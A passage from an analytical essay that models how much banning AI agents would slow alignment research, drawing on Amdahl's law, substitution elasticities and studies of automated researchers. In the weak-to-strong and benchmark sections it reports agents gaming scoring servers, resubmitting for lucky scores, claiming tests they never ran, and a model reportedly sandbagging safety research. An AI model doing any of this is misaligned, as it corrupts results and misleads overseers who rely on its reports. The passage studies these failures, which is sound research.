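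The error gets worse as agents improve. If agents made execution instant, the team would record no execution hours and might think it could give up agents without slowing down, even though the ban would more than double the length of its projects. Anyone who surveys researchers about their time should ask which period their answers describe. Even then, researchers who have worked with agents for long enough may not remember well how long tasks took without them.

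### Waiting for computation

Some of a project's time is spent waiting for hardware, which is neither execution nor judgment. The hardware determines how long a training run takes, whether an agent or a person started it. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains that more machines don't remove this wait, because parts of a training run can't start until earlier parts finish. More chips allow more runs at once, but only something like faster chips would shorten each one.

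Suppose execution takes 50% of a project's time without AI, waiting takes 20% and judgment 30%. If the speedups are the same as before and neither tool shortens the waiting, then

$$S = \frac{0.5/1.5 + 0.2 + 0.3/1.2}{0.5/5 + 0.2 + 0.3/1.2} = \frac{0.783}{0.550} = 1.42.$$

Waiting reduces the slowdown from the ban because it takes the same amount of time with agents as it does under the ban. It takes up 36% of the project with agents, compared with 20% without AI.

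This calculation counts waiting separately from judgment, but researchers can often think while a model trains. If all the judgment in this project could happen during the computation, the 0.2 of waiting would fit within the 0.25 of judgment and add no time, and the factor would be $0.583/0.350 = 1.67$. Most projects probably fall between these cases, since a researcher can plan the next experiment during a run but can't interpret results before they arrive.

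A ban could also lengthen waiting time, since a crashed run may sit idle overnight. If waiting rose from 0.2 to 0.3 under the ban, the slowdown factor without any overlap would be 1.61 instead of 1.42. A good job queue would prevent some of these delays, so it could matter almost as much as the choice of assistant.

### When researchers can change the mix of work

All of these calculations assume that the project contains a fixed amount of each kind of work. Gustafson objected to this assumption. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had run three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was sequential, so Amdahl's formula predicts speedups of about 110 to 200, but the team achieved 1,016 to 1,021. Gustafson argued that people with a more powerful machine run a larger problem in about the same time, rather than the old problem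 faster, and that many processors can share most of the added work.

Researchers with agents may similarly run far more experiments than before. Suppose the team in the first example now runs so many that execution takes up half of its hours. Repeating all of its current work without agents would take $0.5 \times 3.33 + 0.5 = 2.17$ times as long. This overstates the team's loss under the ban, because it would drop the experiments that were worth running only because agents made them quick to run.

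How much alignment research would lose from a ban on AI agents depends on whether execution and judgment are complements or substitutes. They are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other. If a team has defined deception badly, for example, training more detectors on the resulting labels won't help. The two are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. A team that doesn't know which layer of a model to study can think hard about it or train a detector on every layer and compare the scores.

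Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0$ a project needs the two inputs in fixed proportions. Below 1 they are complements and above 1 they are substitutes.

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* draws a similar distinction for alignment. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or AI systems do it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, so the better they understand the problem, the more they get out of the AI. The additive model amounts to perfect substitution, while the multiplicative model corresponds to $\sigma = 1$. One commenter, who supports the multiplicative view from experience, finds language models useful only for questions the commenter could almost have answered already. Another doubts that AI will need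 expert supervision for long.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives a formula for the output of a person who divides time between two kinds of work in the best possible way. With a term added so that judgment can speed up as well, the gain in output is

$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\, h^{\sigma-1}\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)},$$

where $\beta$ is the execution share without AI, $g$ is the speedup of execution and $h$ the speedup of judgment. At $\sigma = 0$ this is Amdahl's law. As $\sigma$ approaches 1 it becomes $g^{\beta} h^{1-\beta}$, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form. The slowdown factor is the value of $U$ with agents divided by its value under the ban. In the Cobb-Douglas case the judgment terms cancel and the first example gives

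$$S = \left(\frac{5}{1.5}\right)^{0.6} = 3.33^{0.6} = 2.06.$$

So the same shares and speedups that gave 1.62 now give 2.06. The table shows other values of $\sigma$ for the same project.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Slowdown factor | Execution's share of hours with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.62 | 26% |
| 0.25 | 1.71 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 42% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.06 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.52 | 86% |

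The factor rises with $\sigma$ because a team that can change its mix of work gets more out of agents. When execution becomes faster, the team moves towards methods that use a lot of it, and a ban would make those methods slow again. Assuming fixed shares can therefore understate the slowdown from a ban. The ceiling of 2.2 also depends on that assumption. At $\sigma = 0.5$, instant execution would raise the factor to about 5.5, and when $\sigma$ is 1 or more there is no ceiling.

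The last column can help show which row applies. If a team's execution share was 60% before it had AI and it still spends most of its hours on execution after adopting agents, $\sigma$ is probably near or above 1. If its execution hours have fallen sharply, Amdahl's law is a decent approximation.

### Kwa's estimate from code output

Kwa developed the formula to estimate how a large rise in code output affects research output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI sped up only coding. In the Cobb-Douglas case, 8 times the code then means $8^{0.5} = 2.83$ times the research output.

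One would expect this answer to depend heavily on $\sigma$, but it hardly does. Kwa starts from the amount of code people produced, which reflects both how fast they code and how much time they choose to spend on it. If $M$ is the rise in code output, then

$$M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}.$$

Fixing $M$ at 8 and choosing a value of $\sigma$ determines both the coding speedup $g$ and the gain in research output $U$.

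| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Implied coding speedup | Time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code and other work are strong complements, researchers with faster tools will spend less of their time coding. Producing 8 times the code would then require an enormous coding speedup, and the time freed would go into other work. If the two are close substitutes, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, so a modest speedup is enough to explain the same increase in code. In both cases, research output rises by a factor of about 2.8. This similarity is partly luck, because $\sigma$ has little effect on the result when $M$ is close to 7.4 but would have more if $M$ were much larger or smaller.

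An eightfold rise in code also rules out the possibility that research needs code and other work in strict proportion, provided the extra code is as useful as the old. If research did need them in strict proportion and coding took half of the time, no coding speedup could have more than doubled the amount of code. Kwa thinks $\sigma$ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that coding has become more than 23 times faster and now takes less than 17% of people's time.

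That proviso is the weak point, because AI may write more lines to do the same job, and Kwa spends much of the analysis on it. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who had both AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise. When Kwa also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, research output rises by a factor of between 1.84 and 2.08.

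Researchers may also be writing code that has little value. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. People may also spend time on code because it has become fun, whereas the formula assumes that they divide their time as well as possible. The effects of these problems multiply, so if AI code were 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it were nearly useless, useful code would increase by a factor of about 2.7 and research output by a factor of only 1.6.

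On the other hand, if AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times faster, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for the gain from coding agents alone. The assumption that half of the time is spent coding is only a rough guess. Claude, rather than a second person, checked the mathematics, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

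Overall progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' output, so a gain in output alone produces a smaller gain in progress. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power 0.55 times computing power raised to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, 2.83 times the research output gives only 1.77 times the progress. By the same rule, a ban that slowed researchers by a factor of 2.06 would slow progress by a factor of about 1.5. This adjustment would be an alternative to counting waiting time separately, since using both would count the shortage of computing power twice. The exponents describe AI development in general, and the adjustment would be smaller for alignment theory, which needs much less computing power.

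Researchers disagree about how far labour can substitute for computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between the two using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In its baseline model, they are strong substitutes, but a shortage of computing power could still hold back progress if AI research requires experiments at the largest scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that computing power and software improved together in such historical data, so it's hard to tell which one caused the progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a shortage of people could also limit progress. If agents can help with only some parts of research, giving them more computing power brings diminishing returns.

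None of this measures a ban directly. Kwa compares researchers who have agents with researchers who had almost no AI, but an answer-only assistant would preserve some of the gain under a ban.

### Code that never reaches a release

Demirer and colleagues have better evidence on how much the extra code is worth, though for software rather than research. They found that the gains shrank between writing code and releasing it. With all the AI tools combined, lines of code rose to 17.3 times their earlier level, files changed to 3.9 times, commits to 2.8 times (a 180% rise), and pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) to 2.5 times. The number of projects that developers worked on rose only to 1.5 times its earlier level, and releases to 1.3 times (a 30% rise).

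Each stage needs some human work to turn the previous stage's output into something larger. Demirer and colleagues model this with two parameters. If the output of one stage rises by a factor $A$ while people's effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output rises by

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\theta$ measures how heavily a stage depends on the output of the stage below it. They fitted the model to the data on autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines of code, and got $\theta \approx 0.75$ and $\sigma \approx 0.25$. With those values, a 228% rise in lines of code produces about 54% more files, 30% more commits and 9% more releases. The measured rises were 51%, 36% and 10%.

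An elasticity of 0.25 means the inputs are strong complements, which conflicts with Kwa's lower limit of 0.5. The simplest explanation is that much of the extra code has little value. By Kwa's method, 17.3 times as many lines of code would imply about 4.2 times the output if coding took half of these developers' time, but the number of releases rose by less than a third.

The comparison is unfair to Kwa in some ways. Counting releases doesn't measure their value, since one release can contain much more than another. The release figure also leaves out autonomous agents, which couldn't publish releases themselves. And the two elasticities don't measure quite the same thing, because Demirer and colleagues hold people's effort at the later stages fixed, while Kwa lets people move their time to where it is most useful. On the other hand, if the extra software had been very valuable, we might expect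 people to have used it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the major app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in how much people used new apps during the apps' first three months.

When Demirer and colleagues used the autocomplete parameters to predict the effects of interactive agents, their model underestimated the gains in files, commits and pull requests. They attribute this to agents also helping with later stages, for example by summarizing changes for a reviewer. If so, a ban would remove help at several stages of a project, and an estimate based only on writing code would understate the slowdown.

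A research paper is more like a release than a commit. If $\sigma$ is about 0.25 in alignment research too, the invented project has a slowdown factor of 1.71, a little above the 1.62 given by Amdahl's law.

### Jones's model of bottlenecks

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much AI could speed up research in any field. His answer depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the tasks it can't do limit overall progress.

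He models progress as an average of the outputs of separate tasks, and the kind of average represents how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and AI raises the output of one without limit. The ordinary average then rises without limit too, but the harmonic average, which gives more weight to small values, never exceeds 2. Amdahl's law uses the harmonic average because the speed of a whole system depends mostly on its slowest parts.

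Jones then lets a research organization move its budget between tasks. Suppose machines account for a third of its spending and become infinitely productive. Under Amdahl's law with fixed shares, progress could rise by a factor of at most $1/(1-\tfrac{1}{3}) = 1.5$. In Jones's model with the harmonic average, the organization shifts the money it saves to the tasks that now hold it back, and progress rises by a factor of 2.25. If AI could do only half of the machine tasks, and the rest needed equipment such as microscopes or particle accelerators, the factor would be 1.44.

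Jones finds that, with the same starting budget, infinitely capable AI could multiply progress by 4 if it took over a quarter of the tasks people now do, and by 225 if it took over 90% of them. The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters far more than how well it does a few of them. A ban on agents narrows that range because it returns running and debugging to people, however capable the assistant is.

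Jones's harmonic case corresponds to $\sigma = 0.5$ in Kwa's formula, which gives a slowdown factor of 1.82 for the invented project. Some evidence for that value comes from earlier work in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The median field was near the harmonic average, though the estimates came from differences between the people on research teams, not between machines. Jones also points out that a computer does in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

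### Many cheap experiments or a few good ones

The right value of $\sigma$ for alignment depends largely on whether running many cheap experiments can make up for choosing them less well. Some evidence suggests it can. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and improved on their results, and they outperformed human researchers.

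*Takes on automating alignment* disputes how impressive this is, because the agents could run more experiments and people who ran as many might have won. This may be right about the agents' talent, but it makes a ban look more damaging. If the agents won by making more attempts, then execution made up for judgment, and an assistant that only answers questions can't run any experiments.

Many weak attempts can be more likely to produce a success than one careful choice. Suppose a careful researcher picks an idea with a 30% chance of working, while an agent's ideas each have a 5% chance. If agents try ten independent ideas, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$.

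But the attempts have to differ from one another. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the team gave each agent a slightly different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of different training data, so that the agents wouldn't all pursue nearly the same idea. Trammell calls the lack of variety among copies of today's models a severe limitation, because their biases are so similar. He thinks further training should eventually allow AI teams to be more varied than human ones, though. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* makes the stronger point that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no replacement for one genius.

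The team also has to recognize which attempts succeeded. Wen and colleagues' agents could send each idea to a server and get back a score. Suppose instead that the only available test passes every idea that works but also passes 10% of those that don't. Ten attempts by agents would then produce on average 0.5 real successes and 0.95 false ones, so about two thirds of the ideas that passed would not work, compared with about a fifth if the careful researcher chose the ideas. Someone would have to sort the real successes from the false ones, and more attempts would mean more sorting.

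Africa sees both sides of this in current practice. He describes Anthropic as keen on research that scales, such as running ten experiments on weak models instead of one expensive experiment on a large model, but less optimistic about generalisation and about breaking problems into parts. He also points to Google DeepMind's work on debate, which has gone slowly even with a very strong team and access to automation. Many of the problems were hard to foresee, such as juries whose members made errors that were too similar, and the team needed benchmarks and datasets before it could improve anything by trial and error. Extra experiments are poor substitutes for judgment until a team has such a benchmark, so $\sigma$ is probably low at first. Having a benchmark raises $\sigma$, which means that losing agents would slow the research more.

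## Running interpretability and evaluation experiments

In most empirical alignment work, a researcher sets up an experiment, runs it, reads the measurements, changes something and runs it again. A benchmark matters most when somebody has to read a result and decide what to run next. Agents can now repeat these steps by themselves, though they read some kinds of measurement much better than others.

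### Finding a feature inside a model

One common interpretability task uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into parts people can recognize. It rebuilds the activations $h$ at one layer as

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f,$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset, each $d_f$ is a direction called a feature, and $z_f$ measures how strongly that feature is active. On any one text, almost all of the $z_f$ are zero. Many features respond to a single concept, such as cats or the Portuguese language, and the task is to find the feature that best fits a given concept.

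*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests ten AI agents on this task, in which they must pick one feature out of 131,072 in Gemma 2 9B. To search for a Portuguese feature, an agent writes test texts, such as Portuguese sentences, their Spanish translations and English sentences about Portugal. It sends up to 64 texts at a time to an interface that returns either the most active features or the activations of features the agent names. The agent then drops the features that also respond to Spanish and writes new texts to distinguish between the rest.

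Claude Opus 5 searched for a cat feature and settled on the one that experts had chosen. It first rejected a candidate that reached 32.92 on sentences about cats. Opus wrote control texts and found that this candidate also reached 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter", so it was detecting the letters "cat" rather than the animal.

Under the ban, an assistant could still write these texts and think of the controls, but a person would have to send them to the interface and paste the activations back. The agents averaged between about 5 and 21 requests per search. If each request takes a person five minutes, as in the debugging example earlier, one search takes between 25 minutes and an hour and three quarters. That is tolerable for one concept, but a hundred concepts would take at least 42 hours, unless the team wrote a script that sends the same kinds of text for every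 concept and gave up the follow-up controls.

The benchmark's interface also hides most of the setup. In a real project somebody has to load the model and get the measuring code to work, and *You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how slow this can be. When an agent runs experiments as scripts, a trivial error after the model has loaded means starting again. Goodfire therefore gave its agents a notebook, which keeps the model in memory so they can rerun a few lines at a time. Goodfire preferred this to tools that only edit the notebook and leave a person to run the code and report the output, which is roughly how people would work under the ban. However, Goodfire gives no timings, and a notebook would also save a person much of the reloading.

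The agents were weakest at interpreting the measurements. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for the experts' features. Agents came close to the experts at finding features that separate texts about the concept from other texts (the best agent scored 92.9 and the experts' features 98.9). They did much worse on steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to push the model towards the concept. The best agent scored 31.5 on steering, against 57.8 for the experts' features. Part of this gap comes from the interface, which let agents measure activations but not steer the model before they submitted.

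Other errors are harder to excuse. When searching for a Portuguese feature, Opus 5 submitted one that responded more strongly to the English control (4.50) than to the Portuguese original (3.81). GLM-5.2 submitted a feature for clinical symptoms that reached 70.25 on a medical history with no symptoms, and called that response negligible. A person pasting those numbers into a conversation by hand might well have noticed the errors. The time an agent saves should therefore count only when its result is right, so the gain is smaller than the agents' speed suggests.

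The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test a claim by removing part of the model and seeing what changes. It also warns of agents that report having run such tests when their code contains none.

### Measuring how often a model misbehaves

A behavioural evaluation follows the same loop, with conversations in place of activations. To measure how often models play along with a user's delusions, for example, a researcher could use the open-source tool described in *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). The researcher describes the behaviour and can add example transcripts. One AI model works out what the description covers and invents scenarios. Another plays the user and simulates any tools the scenario calls for, while the model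 under test responds. A judge model then rates each transcript from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

Researchers do the most hands-on work before the large run. They generate a small sample, read it, decide whether the scenarios capture what they meant, and adjust the description or the prompts. Gupta and colleagues took only a few days to develop four evaluations and run them on 16 models. They generated three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, for a total of 19,200 conversations.

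Much of this could continue under a ban. Bloom's models write messages, scenarios and scores, while ordinary software passes the text between them, and the tools in the scenarios are simulated. A rule against running code that a model has just written would not affect the pipeline. A person would have to install it, fix crashes, start the runs and edit the settings after reading each sample, with an assistant suggesting the edits. But a ban that counted any model holding a long conversation unattended as an agent would also stop the 19,200 conversations. Evaluations of what AI agents do with real tools study the agents themselves, so a ban would have to exempt these evaluations or end them.

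Reading transcripts remains necessary even when the judge model is good. On 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores. Gupta and colleagues also instructed models to show ten odd behaviours and checked whether Bloom could distinguish these models from the normal ones. It could for every behaviour except self-promotion. When the team read those transcripts, they found that the normal model promoted itself just as often. The evaluation had worked, but its scores alone looked the same as a failure.

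Agents can also build the whole test, including choosing what to measure, but so far they do this poorly. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent create benchmarks for AI research agents and varied how much guidance a person gave it beforehand. Without guidance, the agent made a benchmark so easy that its own underlying model, Muse Spark 1.1, scored 90. When a one-sentence instruction asked for a benchmark about whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms, the model still scored 84.4. Its score fell to 43.5 when the agent was given a detailed specification and a curated set of sources.

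The benefit was smaller on a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that others had already tried without success, where replacing one sentence with detailed directions lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 90.7 to 84.4. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and the unaided result comes from a single run. A low score can also mean a broken test, so Li and colleagues used AI judges to check validity, and the check caught one version that had leaked its own answers. Still, the experiment suggests that much of the human contribution lies in working out how to measure something, and that naming it isn't enough.

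### Ten alignment failures with benchmarks

Agents have done much better when people supplied the measurements, but only recently. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, May 2025) gave agents research questions and starter code from published AI papers, and the best agent completed 0.5% of the experiments correctly from design to conclusion. Many failures were in execution, such as missing pieces of code and misconfigured software.

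An August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, shows how much progress agents have made. The researchers chose ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, they picked a small open model for the agents to repair, three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on, and another benchmark that the agents never saw.

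Four agents first surveyed the literature on the failure. Five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on each benchmark by the fraction of the possible improvement it had achieved,

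$$c = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}},$$

and combined the fractions by their geometric mean. A method that left any of the benchmarks no better than before therefore scored zero. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. In every case the best method also improved the result on the unseen benchmark, and the gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. The gains also mostly persisted in open-ended audits, where an AI auditor tried to draw out the bad behaviour over several turns.

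For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method for the same benchmarks. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The contest was uneven because the study compared expert judgment without experiments to an agent's judgment with many experiments. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, and noise inflates a best score. Chen and colleagues decline to treat it as a direct comparison. But the handicap resembles an extreme form of the ban, since the researchers could use AI to search for papers and write up ideas but couldn't run any experiments.

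Human starting ideas didn't help the agents either. In 30 further runs, the agents first tested one researcher's idea faithfully and were then free to change or abandon it. Their scores were similar to those from 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference. All the runs began with the same literature survey, so even the agents without a human idea had plenty of earlier human work to build on. The result is good evidence that a human doesn't need to choose the first method if a bad one can soon be detected from a reliable score.

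People had already made the harder choices: which failures to study, how to define and measure each one, and which abilities the model had to keep. Improvements generalized when the agents trained against several benchmarks that tested for the same failure in different ways, but not when they trained against only one. The jailbreak set, for example, combined three kinds of attack. The study defines deception much as MASK does. If Smith and colleagues are right that models treat many MASK prompts as fiction, an agent could improve the score for years without discovering this problem.

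Chen and colleagues name two kinds of problem that their method doesn't cover. Some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or too rare in today's models for anyone to have built one. Others may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days. Testing each fix would then take days too, so an agent couldn't try 150 of them.

Under a ban, an assistant could still write each training method as a complete program. Suppose a person then spent 20 minutes on each attempt, starting it, fixing crashes and pasting in the results. The 150 attempts would take 50 hours of that person's work. The agents finished their search within two days and needed very little human work. A good job queue would reduce the 20 minutes, and the person might be able to stop after fewer attempts.

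The same approach has had some success on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tried over 50 solutions. The best solution raised the early version's score in the alignment audit to 65%, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was working on.

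### Weak-to-strong supervision

The earlier weak-to-strong experiment by Wen and colleagues had a more striking result and more trouble with its score. The weaker model, which labels the training data, stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The team measured the share of the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}},$$

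where $P$ is the trained model's performance, $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak teacher's, and $P_{\text{strong}}$ is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct labels.

Two members of the team spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 of it within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. If the two people worked eight hours a day, the agents worked about seven times as many hours.

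The team allowed the agents unlimited submissions to the scoring server, so the 0.97 partly reflects tuning to the test. The agents also found ways to cheat that nobody on the team had predicted. One was to change a single answer, resubmit, and learn the correct label from whether the score went up. On coding problems, the agents ran the programs to see which worked, so they didn't need the weak teacher. Chen and colleagues guarded against some of this in the later study by having agents submit trained models instead of answers. The researchers still confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded them. Mostly, the agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

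Success on small models also transferred unevenly. The method that did best on the chat data also worked on mathematics and coding, but another failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, but whatever the reason, the quick experiments hadn't removed the need for slow ones.

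The team's development notes contain some of the most useful evidence about a ban. When the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any results were in, the agents made much worse progress. The ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded principled didn't work. Agents that proposed ideas as they went could drop an unpromising one after its first bad result.

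An answer-only assistant could write such a pool in one reply, and a job queue could run it overnight, but the queue would keep running variants of an idea that had failed early in the evening. Under a ban, a researcher would have to choose between running fewer experiments and planning more of them without seeing earlier results. The team didn't validate this finding at full scale, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

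The two studies also seem to disagree about guidance. Wen and colleagues' agents did much better when each received a different, vaguely worded direction, but Chen and colleagues' agents gained nothing from different human ideas. The agents in Chen and colleagues' later study used a newer model and shared a literature survey, which might have given them enough ideas to choose from. The human ideas they received were also much more specific than the directions in the earlier study, and a team may benefit from different directions without benefiting from detailed instructions.

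### From toy models to real ones

A single research agenda can move from quick, clear experiments to slow, ambiguous ones within months. In June 2025, Braun, an interpretability researcher, described one case in *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*. Braun's team was working on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a network's weights into simpler parts. For most of the project, the team had tested its current method on toy models with many combinations of settings, studied the resulting figures, and then either tested more settings or changed the training process.

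The researchers had over 20 possible loss functions (the quantities minimized in training) and other adjustments to consider, too many to test all at once. They also wanted to understand how the settings affected one another, which takes more runs than finding a single good combination. Braun thought many agents could each do a few rounds of experiments and pass a shortlist of results to people. Designing good new loss functions would be too hard for the models of the time. Even so, Braun estimated that 6 to 12 months of improvements to tooling, without better models, could make the work 3 to 5 times faster than it had been a year earlier.

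Two months later, Braun cut the estimate for the current work to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Tests that used to take less than an hour now took more than three hours, the measurements were less clear, and the researchers had to think harder about which variants to run.

By Amdahl's law, the two kinds of work must differ in how much of each the tools speed up. A gain of 3 to 5 times requires speeding up at least 67% to 80% of the work, while 33% to 50% is enough for a gain of 1.5 to 2 times.

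Longer runs alone needn't have made agents less useful. In an eight-hour day, a researcher can run eight one-hour tests in sequence, but only two three-hour tests. An agent working around the clock could run 24 of the short tests or eight of the long ones, so its advantage would grow from three times as many tests to four times as many. But it can use the night only if it can tell from one result what to run next. Less clear measurements prevent this, so they are probably the most important of the three causes.

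Progress on parameter decomposition had been limited largely by execution and was becoming limited by judgment, although the research question hadn't changed. One researcher forecast that a ban on agents would have delayed the work much more during the toy-model phase than two months later. Agents have improved a great deal since those forecasts, so the difference between them is more informative than the size of either. A commenter who had already built very quick feedback loops expected to gain more from better infrastructure and methods for choosing settings than from agents, and both would remain available under a ban.

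### The case for more scored tasks

If clear scores make agents useful, one response is to develop scores for more safety problems. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes a large benchmark, not yet built, that would cover many kinds of safety research. Smaller tests, including Tan and colleagues' feature searches, cover parts of the field, but safety research has nothing comparable to the benchmarks that measure progress in AI research generally.

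One argument for a safety research benchmark is that it could show researchers which tasks each model does reliably and give AI companies a public ranking to compete on. It might also reveal a model that deliberately does safety research badly. According to frmsaul, OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing this. Suitable tasks include finding hidden flaws planted in a model and resisting jailbreaks, because anyone can check the result even if they don't trust the agent that produced it.

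frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and that some questions resist scoring, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Better safety agents might also speed up AI research in general. frmsaul expects that effect to be small because so much money and talent already goes there. The more serious difficulty is the quality of the scores. Wen and colleagues went to considerable trouble to make theirs resistant to cheating and still failed to foresee how agents would cheat, and Li and colleagues' agents needed detailed human direction to build a demanding test.

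A successful benchmark programme would make a ban more harmful to alignment research, but it would also make confined agents a better alternative. An agent working on a scored task needs a model to train and a server that returns a score, but it may not need internet access. When Chen and colleagues removed internet access from their sycophancy agents, they detected no loss, while removing the literature survey cut the improvement from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was run only once, so this is weak evidence.

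### Estimating the speedup

None of these studies timed the same alignment experiment with an agent and with an answer-only assistant. Outside alignment, Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that 81% of 1,260 social scientists had tried chatbots for research but only 20% used coding agents. The agent users posted more working papers, but researchers at top universities were more likely to use agents, so the difference is weak evidence of what the agents contributed.

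As a rough model of one experimental round, suppose that a researcher without AI spends 40 minutes writing and fixing code, 10 minutes launching the run and 10 minutes reading a clear score. An assistant cuts the coding to 10 minutes but adds 5 minutes of copying, so the round takes 35 minutes of the researcher's time instead of 60, a speedup of 1.7. With an agent, the researcher spends only 10 minutes briefing and checking it, a speedup of 6.

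If the measurements are unclear and the researcher has to study them for 30 minutes with or without AI, the same round takes 80 minutes without AI, 55 with the assistant and 40 with the agent. The speedup falls to 1.5 for the assistant and 2 for the agent.

| Figure | Kind of evidence | Quick runs, clear score | Slow runs, unclear measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project with better agent tools (Braun) | One researcher's forecast | 3 to 5 | 1.5 to 2 |
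| Coding tasks that METR staff gave to agents | A language model's estimate from transcripts | 1.5 to 13, not separated by type | No separate figure |
| One round with an agent | Assumption | 6 | 2 |
| One round with an assistant | Assumption | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| **Range for agents** | Estimates and assumptions combined | **3 to 10** | **1.5 to 3** |
| **Range for answer-only assistants** | Assumption | **1.3 to 2.5** | **1.2 to 1.6** |

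The ranges cover the time researchers spend working on experiments, including reading a result to choose the next run. They exclude waiting for computation and deciding what to measure. For quick runs, the lower end for agents is Braun's 3, because a whole project can't speed up by more than the part that speeds up most. The upper end is below METR's 13 because staff chose tasks that suited an agent. For slow runs, the upper end of 3 allows for improvements in agents since 2025. An assistant helps most when it can write a long program that works almost immediately, and least when the code is short and needs frequent copying.

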